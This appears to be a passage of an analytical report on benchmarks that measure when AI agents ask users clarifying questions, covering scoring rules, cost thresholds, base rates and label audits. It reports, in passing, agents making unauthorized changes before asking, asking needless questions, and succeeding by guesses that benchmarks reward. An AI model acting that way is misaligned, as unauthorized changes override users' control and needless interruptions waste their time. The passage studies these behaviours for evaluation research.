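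On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate of the four models and the worst Ask-F1. It asked 4.7 questions per task, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4, and almost three quarters of its questions matched no blocker. If a quarter of those unmatched questions were sensible, crediting them would raise its Ask-F1 from 30% to 39%. That would move it from last place to second if the other models' scores stayed the same.

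Models with similar pass rates can also have very different Ask-F1 scores. Over both kinds of task, GLM-5.1 passed 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20%, but they scored 30% and 43% on Ask-F1. The published figures imply that GLM asked more questions. It addressed 42% of an average of 3.8 blockers, or about 1.6 per task, and only 23% of its questions were relevant, so it must have asked about seven per task. The same calculation gives between four and five for Gemini. This contradicts Trinh and colleagues' statement on the benchmark's website that GLM asked fewer questions. They also say it was more efficient at turning the answers into finished tasks.

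Newer models score far higher. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the HiL-Bench leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These scores correspond to whole numbers of the benchmark's 300 tasks, so they are evidently pass@3 and not Ask-F1. The margins of error are about four points, too wide to separate the three. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% and GPT-5.4 has 9.7%. The paper gives Opus 4.6 only 24% over all tasks, and the leaderboard includes no explanation for the difference, so it is safest to compare leaderboard scores only with one another.

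The best agents can therefore complete almost four out of five of these tasks in at least one of three attempts, so the early results are out of date. But a pass rate doesn't show how many questions an agent asked. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks with commercial coding agents and varied the agents' instructions. When the instructions told the agent that it must ask or it would fail, Codex, running GPT-5.5, improved from 7% to 53%, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions the researchers found for it.

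One instruction that helped Claude Code was that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". This is good advice on HiL-Bench, where every task has at least three blockers and the code doesn't contain the answers. In ordinary work, it would make an agent interrupt people for information it could look up. Instructions that fit the benchmark can therefore raise the pass rate without improving the agent's judgment about when to ask.

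### When a guess succeeds

Task success can't replace a label for each question, because an agent can also succeed by a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed without knowing what the user meant. The agents see through a camera the user wears, as in smart glasses, and carry out requests on websites, such as adding a product to a shopping cart. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in view. The agent could ask which one the user meant and would get a fixed reply that settled it. The score depended only on the final state of the website, so an agent could succeed without asking.

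GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded on 23 of the 28 tasks and asked a question on one. For each success, Chen and colleagues checked whether the request and everything the agent had seen by the time it selected the item it kept were enough to identify what the wearer meant. In 20 of the 23, at least two plausible readings were still open, and they called for different choices. Of the other three, the agent had received the reply in one, had seen enough in another, and the last was unclear.

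Terra's success rate on these tasks was 82%, but only two of its 28 runs succeeded with clearly sufficient information. The other models were similar. Across four models, the request was still ambiguous in 69 of 78 successful runs. Six models asked only three questions in 168 runs, and the three runs with a question all succeeded.

But Terra probably wasn't guessing at random. An agent that picked blindly between two readings would succeed on about 14 of the 28 tasks, so something in the video or the wording must usually have made one reading more likely. An ambiguous request therefore doesn't prove that the agent should have asked. To label these runs, a builder also needs to know how harmful a mistake would be and how disruptive a question would be.

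### The trade-off inside Ask-F1

Ask-F1 has no explicit price for a question, but its formula still fixes a trade-off. Suppose an agent has asked $n$ questions about a task with $k$ blockers, and $m$ of the questions each matched a different blocker. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2m}{n + k}$$

Another question always adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and adds 2 to the top if it matches a new blocker. If the chance of a match is $q$, the question raises the expected score only when

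$$q > \frac{m}{n+k} = \frac{\text{Ask-F1}}{2}$$

An agent with a score of 0.60 should therefore ask a further question only if that question has more than a 30% chance of matching a blocker. An agent that has matched no blockers has a score of 0, so another question can't lower its score, however unlikely it is to match. The break-even point depends on the agent's current score, not on how serious a mistake would be or how busy the user is.

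This can put agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent works on the quarterly report, which has four blockers, and finds two of them by asking two questions. Its Ask-F1 is 4/6 = 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the first agent, which asked six questions and found three blockers. Now suppose each missed blocker does the user 100 units of harm and each question does 10. The first agent missed one blocker and asked six questions, for a total of 160. The second missed two and asked two, for a total of 220. The user is better off with the first agent, even though its Ask-F1 is lower.

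If each question carries a penalty of 25, both agents have a total penalty of 250. Ask-F1 ranks these two agents correctly only if a question is more than a quarter as bad for the user as a missed gap. That might well be true for a manager who bills by the hour, but the builder would have to check.

### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues instead measure how much the questions help. They divide the percentage-point gain in an agent's score from having the ask tool by the total number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, the ask tool raised the pass@3 of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points. But GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet.

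Gain per question is useful for comparing two agents that improve by the same amount. Otherwise it tends to favour agents that rarely ask. On the office tasks of TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its attempts and gained 4.8 points, or 0.24 per question. GPT-5.2 gained more, 6.5 points, but 0.04 per question. A company that cares mainly about finished work might still prefer GPT-5.2.

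Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time seems more valuable. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of three descriptions of the user. The "supervisor" was sitting in a live session, waiting to answer questions. The "standard" user was busy with other work but available. The "executive" was not to be disturbed unless going ahead would lead to a factual failure. The results come from 300 runs on MCP-Atlas for each description, and the gains are in the average checkpoint score:

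| User description | Questions asked | Gain from the ask tool | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |

The agent responded to both the descriptions and the tasks. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the user was a supervisor and the missing information was outcome-critical, and 0.22 when the user was an executive and the missing information was benign.

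The agent gained as much per question with the executive as it did without any description, although its total gain was 6.6 points smaller. This ratio is an average over all questions, but an agent deciding whether to ask needs to know how much the next question would add. The agent asked 62 more questions with no description than with the executive. Over 300 runs, the 6.6-point difference amounts to about a third of a task's checkpoints per extra question. With the supervisor, the agent asked 80 more questions than with no description and gained another 2.3 points. That is less than a tenth of a task's checkpoints per extra question, which is small enough that it may be chance.

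An executive might reasonably accept an interruption that saves a third of a task but not one that saves a tenth. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't quantify the cost of interaction, so their figures can't show where to stop asking. They also use the same labels for all three users, but one label can't be right for both a supervisor who would welcome a question and an executive who would resent it.

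### A threshold based on known costs

If a builder does know the costs, they can work out the label with a short calculation. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), language models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan application, and could then act on each prediction or escalate the decision to a person.

Let $p$ be the probability that the prediction is correct, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong one, and $c_\ell$ the cost of having a person review the decision. Acting on a correct prediction costs nothing, so acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. Escalating always costs $c_\ell$. The model should therefore escalate when

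$$1 - p > \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

This is a special case of the value-of-information rule, in which a person's review always settles the matter.

In one of the paper's examples, the model learns that lenders approved 91% of applications from people with credit scores above 700. A prediction of approval for such an applicant has a 9% chance of being wrong. Suppose a mistake costs four times as much as a review. Acting then has an expected cost of 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 reviews, less than the one review that escalating would cost, so the label is "act". If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, the expected cost of acting is 1.8 reviews and the label is "escalate". The label changes when a mistake costs about 11 reviews, even though the applicant, the evidence and the prediction are the same.

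Each label records whether escalating was warranted given the information available to the model, so the lender's actual decision on this application doesn't change either one.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models and estimated the accuracy at which each would escalate half of its decisions. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family. The thresholds would be right if a mistake were about two times and 11 times as bad as a review, respectively, so neither is wrong until someone specifies how bad a mistake is relative to a review.

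The researchers scored GPT-5-mini's decisions assuming that one mistake is as bad as four reviews. The model made the right choice 64.7% of the time when the prompt didn't state this ratio and 75.8% when it did. With more reasoning as well, it reached 87.1%. The first figure partly measures whether the model shared the researchers' assumption, so a benchmark that penalises unnecessary questions should tell the agent how large the penalty is.

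DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that their study covers only binary predictions and assumes known, fixed costs, whereas real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. The agent with the quarterly report has many possible actions, can search for the answer, and has to decide whether to ask and what to ask. It also has to estimate its own chance of being wrong. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models' escalation rates implied average expected accuracies of 76% to 97%, depending on the model. Their actual average accuracies were 75% to 80%.

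Even with known costs, counting correct labels gives too much weight to close decisions. If a mistake costs four reviews, a case with a 24% chance of error gets the label "act" and one with a 26% chance gets "escalate". Choosing wrongly in either case costs the user only 0.04 of a review on average. Acting when the chance of error is 50% costs an extra review on average, but also counts as one wrong decision. A builder who has the probabilities and costs needed for the labels can avoid this by adding up the expected costs of the agent's choices.

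## Checking the labels against real use and against each other

Even a sound scoring rule gives misleading results if the mix of cases is unrealistic or some of the labels are wrong. A builder can check for both problems before releasing a benchmark, and readers can do much of the same checking if the builder publishes the cases.

### The share of cases that call for a question

Benchmark builders usually choose how many of their cases call for a question. In HiL-Bench, every case does. In an experiment with Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either an intact GitHub issue or a shortened one, in about equal numbers, and recorded whether they asked anything. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with a prompt that strongly encouraged questions. It asked questions on 3% of the intact issues (false alarms) and failed to ask on 18% of the shortened ones (misses).

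Sonnet 4 is now an old model, but its figures illustrate a problem that affects any agent. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that are underspecified, $h$ the share of those on which the agent asks, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of its questions that are called for is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,h}{s\,h + (1-s)\,f}$$

Suppose Sonnet 4 gets 1,000 tasks, half of them underspecified. It asks for help on 410 of the 500 underspecified tasks (82%) and 15 of the 500 complete ones (3%), so 96% of its questions are called for. If only 5% of the tasks are underspecified, then at the same rates it asks on 41 of the 50 underspecified tasks and about 29 of the 950 complete ones, so only 59% of its questions are called for.

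| Underspecified tasks | Questions called for | Unnecessary questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 410 | 15 | 96% |
| 20% | 164 | 24 | 87% |
| 5% | 41 | 28.5 | 59% |
| 1% | 8.2 | 29.7 | 22% |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, but a user who nearly always gives complete instructions would find it much more annoying than one would expect from its benchmark score.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. If Sonnet 4 was tested on about 250 intact issues, a 3% rate is seven or eight false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 6%. With 5% of tasks underspecified, the precision could be from 42% to 74%.

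The ranking of agents can change too. With moderate encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 24% false alarms and 9% misses, so it made the right choice 84% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked and was right 50% of the time. If only 5% of tasks were underspecified, Sonnet 3.5 would be right 77% of the time and Qwen 95%, without either having changed. (Whether a user would prefer Qwen depends on how bad a miss is, which a count of right choices ignores.)

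Some benchmarks have a less even mix of ambiguous and unambiguous tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests whether agents make unauthorized changes while doing a task, reports 495 runs on ambiguous tasks and 1,716 on unambiguous ones, so 22% of its runs call for a question. On the ambiguous tasks, agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs. On the unambiguous ones, agents asked unnecessary questions at rates ranging from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

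Those rates come from an automatic check that counts a run only if the agent changed nothing, failed the task and ended with a question, so it misses needless questions from agents that later completed the task. The percentages imply that 27 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29 failures on unambiguous tasks met these conditions, which means that, if the labels are right, the model failed mostly because it stopped to ask.

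Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the share in ordinary work, and the 5% used here is only an assumption. If a benchmark's builder reports misses and false alarms separately, a company can put its own share into the formula.

### Cues that give the test away

An agent may score well because something in the test reveals that it should ask, most obviously an instruction to do so. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote three versions of this instruction. The "neutral" version tells the agent to ask if anything is unclear and otherwise proceed. The "moderate" version allows it to skip questions only if it is "absolutely sure all details are complete". The "strong" version warns that "even minor ambiguities can affect the outcome" and tells the agent to prioritise asking.

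The table gives the percentage of intact issues and of shortened issues on which each agent asked. A perfect agent would have 0% and 100%.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8%, 56% | 10%, 58% | 3%, 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0%, 19% | 24%, 91% | 36%, 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0%, 3% | 2%, 10% | 6%, 34% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30%, 69% | 8%, 17% | 4%, 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46%, 43% | 95%, 91% | 93%, 94% |
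| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The wording of the prompt changed some results more than the choice of model did. Sonnet 3.5 went from asking questions on about a fifth of the shortened issues to about nine tenths, while Deepseek-v2 asked less the more it was encouraged. Llama 3.1 70B asked more, but about equally often on shortened and complete issues, so the encouragement didn't help it tell them apart. Between the neutral and strong prompts, only Sonnet 4 asked more often on shortened issues and less often on complete ones, which greater willingness to ask can't explain.

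The strong prompt also makes the "no question needed" label harder to defend. An agent that asks about a minor ambiguity in an intact issue is following its instructions, but the benchmark records a false alarm. The neutral prompt also raises the possibility that details are missing, so it isn't fully neutral. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked.

The text of the task can also be a cue. In Ambig-SWE, an agent could decide when to ask just from how short the issue is. A builder should test simple rules, such as "ask if the issue has fewer than 100 words", as Pochampally did with risk words in DelegationBench. If a word-count rule matches the labels about as well as the best agent does, a high score is poor evidence of judgment. The builder can then make the two versions of each issue similar in length, for example by replacing each deleted detail with an irrelevant one.

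The presence of an ask tool can also reveal that a task is missing information. In HiL-Bench, the runs that test asking have both the tool and a gap, so an agent that has learned to associate the two could do well without recognising any particular gap. In a product such as Claude Code, the tool is always available, so its presence doesn't indicate whether the current request is incomplete. To reproduce that, a benchmark should include complete tasks with the same tool and instructions.

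More asking doesn't necessarily improve results, either. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to question its simulated website users, the share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100% across 296 combinations of task and persona. Average task completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change that may well be due to chance, and the agent took about a third more steps. A benchmark that gave credit for asking would have shown a large improvement. This isn't a clean test of the value of asking, though, because some of the simulated users' answers contained invented conditions.

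### What users do in real sessions

Records of real work could show whether the gaps in a benchmark resemble the ones agents meet in practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The collection first appeared in April 2026, but the figures here come from the September version, which has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories.

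In the sessions with Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they pushed back afterwards by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. These figures alone don't establish that the agent should have asked far more often.

The first difficulty is the annotation. Two people sorted 90 prompts into corrections, rejections, failure reports and no pushback, and agreed on 80 of them, for a kappa of 0.83. But a small language model, Qwen-3.5-9B, labelled the full collection, and it matched the people's final labels on only 67 of 100 prompts, or 79 when the labels were reduced to pushback or no pushback. GPT-5.4 matched 74 and 83, but Baumann and colleagues chose the cheaper model because each label required reading the whole session up to that point.

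If the 21% error rate applied across the collection, the true rate of pushback could be as low as about 25%, if every error were a false report, or as high as about 67%, if every error were a missed case. The errors probably run both ways, so the true rate is likely to be closer to the reported 45.7%, but that figure is not a precise measurement. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking these labels at face value.

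Even perfect annotation wouldn't reveal how many questions agents should have asked but didn't, because users push back for many reasons. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, then interrupted and repeated the request word for word when it began running installation commands. The request was already clear, so the agent had nothing to ask. In another, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available field in a programming interface, which the agent could have found without asking. The "correction" category also includes users who changed their minds, and an earlier question would not have revealed a preference they didn't have yet.

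Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a breakdown of why users interrupt Claude Code, based on 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
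| To change the requirements | 5% |

The table lists only the common reasons, so the percentages don't add up to 100%. Only the first row might be good evidence that the agent should have asked a question, and that row combines gaps in the request with corrections of ordinary mistakes.

How often users interrupt also depends on how they supervise. Anthropic found that new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users more often let Claude Code act without approving each step, so they had more occasions to interrupt it later. The same mistake by the agent could therefore lead to an interruption in one session and a refused approval in another.

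A lack of interruptions is weak evidence too. The user may not be watching, or may not notice the problem until a week later. If a user abandons the agent's work entirely, the session may never enter SWE-chat, because developers publish the logs along with the code they keep.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies cover different users and periods, and their counting methods may differ too. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to the AskUserQuestion tool, and a count of such calls would miss questions that an agent writes as ordinary text at the end of a turn.

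Real sessions are still the best place to estimate the share of cases that call for a question. A builder could draw 400 turns at random, end each log before the agent's decision, and have people judge whether it should have asked. If they said yes in 5% of turns, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. For an agent with Sonnet 4's error rates, the precision of its questions would range from 46% if the true share were 3% to 67% if it were 7%. Sampling only turns with interruptions would take less work, but it would miss every gap the user failed to notice.

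### Auditing the answer key

Checking the mix of cases doesn't show whether the individual labels are right, so somebody has to read them. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful model, although their answer keys cover whole tasks, not whether an agent should have asked for help. Their system, GRADUS, generates difficult tasks for customer-service agents and in-car assistants, each with a reference solution. To check each solution, it runs it and compares the result with what an agent achieved.

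Two annotators then reviewed 137 tasks without conferring. They read the company's policy, the task, the starting state and the reference solution, and answered three questions:

1. Is this outcome what a competent assistant that follows the policy should produce?
2. Would a real user plausibly make this request in this way?
3. Could a good assistant reach the same outcome with different steps, details or order?

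The percentages below average the two annotators' answers:

| Tasks | Correct | Natural request | Contrived request | Key not too strict | Key much too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (32) | 87.5% | 26.6% | 20.3% | 18.8% | 10.9% |
| Retail (26) | 100% | 46.2% | 21.2% | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| In-car (79) | 90.5% | 88.6% | 0% | 81.0% | 5.7% |

Both annotators accepted the outcome as correct in 121 of the 137 tasks. The other 16 had passed all the automatic checks, so a solution that runs successfully is not necessarily the right one. The three questions also revealed different problems. Every retail key was correct, but annotators rated the request as contrived more than a fifth of the time.

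On the airline tasks, the annotators agreed about correctness 81% of the time, but about whether a request was acceptably realistic only 59% of the time. Corrected for chance with Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable than kappa when most answers are the same, the figures were 0.79 and 0.40. A builder should therefore be more cautious about discarding a task because one person finds it artificial than because they find it incorrect.

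An earlier stage of the same project shows how a wrong answer key can penalise an agent for acting correctly. One airline task required the agent to refuse a cancellation because the customer had already flown part of the trip. In the database, however, the airline had cancelled that flight, which made the customer eligible. The agent checked the flight's status and correctly cancelled the booking, and Ping and colleagues' software traced the mismatch to the task.

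All three questions also apply to labels about asking. The auditor would judge whether a competent assistant would ask at this point, whether a real user would leave this detail out, and whether the key rejects other reasonable behaviour, such as asking later, wording the question differently or looking the answer up. It would be better if auditors wrote down their verdict before seeing the label. Ping and colleagues' annotators saw the reference solution first and may have leaned towards accepting it.

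The most useful cases to read are those where a good agent disagrees with the label. Sonnet 4's 3% false-alarm rate on Ambig-SWE amounts to questions on perhaps eight issues. Some issues in the underlying dataset have tests for things the issue never mentions, so a few of those questions may have been sensible. If four were, the false-alarm rate would drop by half, and precision, assuming 5% of tasks are underspecified, would rise from 59% to about 74%. Auditors should also read a random sample of cases where the agent and the label agree, because both can be wrong.

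### Labelling the same cases twice

An audit uses one kind of judgment to check a finished label. Labeling the same cases both by outcome and by human judgment, with neither group knowing the other's results, would reveal more. For example, a benchmark builder could take 200 underspecified tasks and run agents on each many times, with and without the missing answer. Separately, people would read the log up to the decision point and judge whether the agent should ask for help. A limited search found no study that has done this in full.

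Chen and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they found that the request was still ambiguous in 69 of 78 successful runs on the smart-glasses tasks. But the review left out the 34 failures among the four models' 112 scored runs, and the reviewers judged only whether the request was ambiguous, not whether a question was justified.

Huang and colleagues recorded whether each run on their underspecified tasks included an explicit request for information or permission. When a run did, they substituted results from three full-information runs of the same task, model and harness to estimate what would have happened if someone had answered. This estimate assumes that the reply would have helped the agent as much as a complete request, and it leaves out any violation the agent committed before asking.

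Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people and a simulated user whether the assistant's last answer in each of 89 conversations would have satisfied them. The verdicts matched in 72 cases (81%). Much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most answers were satisfactory, and the kappa calculated from their table is only 0.37. The simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected, so outcome labels based on it would miss nearly half of what these judges considered failures. Eighty of the 89 conversations had only one human judge, and some of the disagreement may come from individual taste.

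A full comparison would sort the cases into four groups:

| | Agents usually fail without the answer | Agents usually succeed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges would ask | The question was both warranted and needed | A sensible default was right, or the judges overlooked information the agent could find |
| Judges would go ahead | An unlikely case, or a requirement with no visible clue | No question was called for |

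Cases in the two mixed cells may be correctly labeled. With the hundred quarterly reports, a builder who threw out the 80 cases where a question was warranted but not needed would discard sound labels.

Judges would provide more information by estimating the chance that going ahead will lead to a wrong result. The builder can then group cases with similar estimates and compare them with what happened. If the judges say 20% for a hundred different requests, about 20 should fail for lack of the answer, give or take eight. If 45 fail, the judges may have underestimated the risk, or the builder may have chosen unusual users, as in iPrefBench, where experts preferred answers that differed from the app's defaults. Either way, the builder would know which cases to look at, which they couldn't learn from a single agreement figure.

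### Whether successful training validates the labels

Another way researchers sometimes support their labels is by showing that a model can learn from them. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench tasks. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and held back 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

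The model earned 0.3 for each question that matched a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it earned a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Precision, recall and pass rates rose on the held-back tasks. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its questions on database tasks, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues call this transfer their strongest evidence that knowing when to seek help is a general skill. They conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty".

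The results count against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model merely learned to ask more questions. Doing so would have found more blockers, but it would probably have lowered precision. The higher pass rates also show that the extra answers were useful on these tasks.

But they can't show that the labels are right, because the same method produced the labels in both sets, with the same criteria for blockers and the same language model matching questions to them. If that method wrongly treated every request for confirmation as irrelevant, a model trained on the database tasks would learn not to ask for confirmation, and its score on the programming tasks would improve because their labels contain the same error.

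The tasks also share a feature that ordinary work lacks, which is that there is always something to ask about. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55 in total. If $q$ is the chance that a question matches, it pays to ask when

$$0.55\,q > 0.1\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \frac{0.1}{0.65} \approx 15\%$$

A model could learn to ask whenever it has a one-in-six chance of finding a gap, and this would work equally well in both domains. That habit might be a poor one with a user whose requests are usually complete, but the problem wouldn't show up in either the training or the test.

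A stronger test would use labels made by a different method. The trained model could attempt Ambig-SWE's intact issues, to check whether training had increased its false alarms, and then DelegationBench's scenarios, whose labels come from human votes. Because DelegationBench's annotators often disagreed, only a large drop in score would be a warning.

Ping and colleagues did something closer to this with GRADUS. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on their generated tasks and tested it on existing benchmarks whose tasks were not used in training. On the part of CAR-Bench that tests ambiguous requests to an in-car assistant, the model's success rate rose from 43% to 74%. The training tasks used the same tools and policies as the test, and two of the paper's authors had also helped build CAR-Bench, so the two sets of answers aren't fully independent. But the model was at least graded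 against an answer key that the training method hadn't produced.
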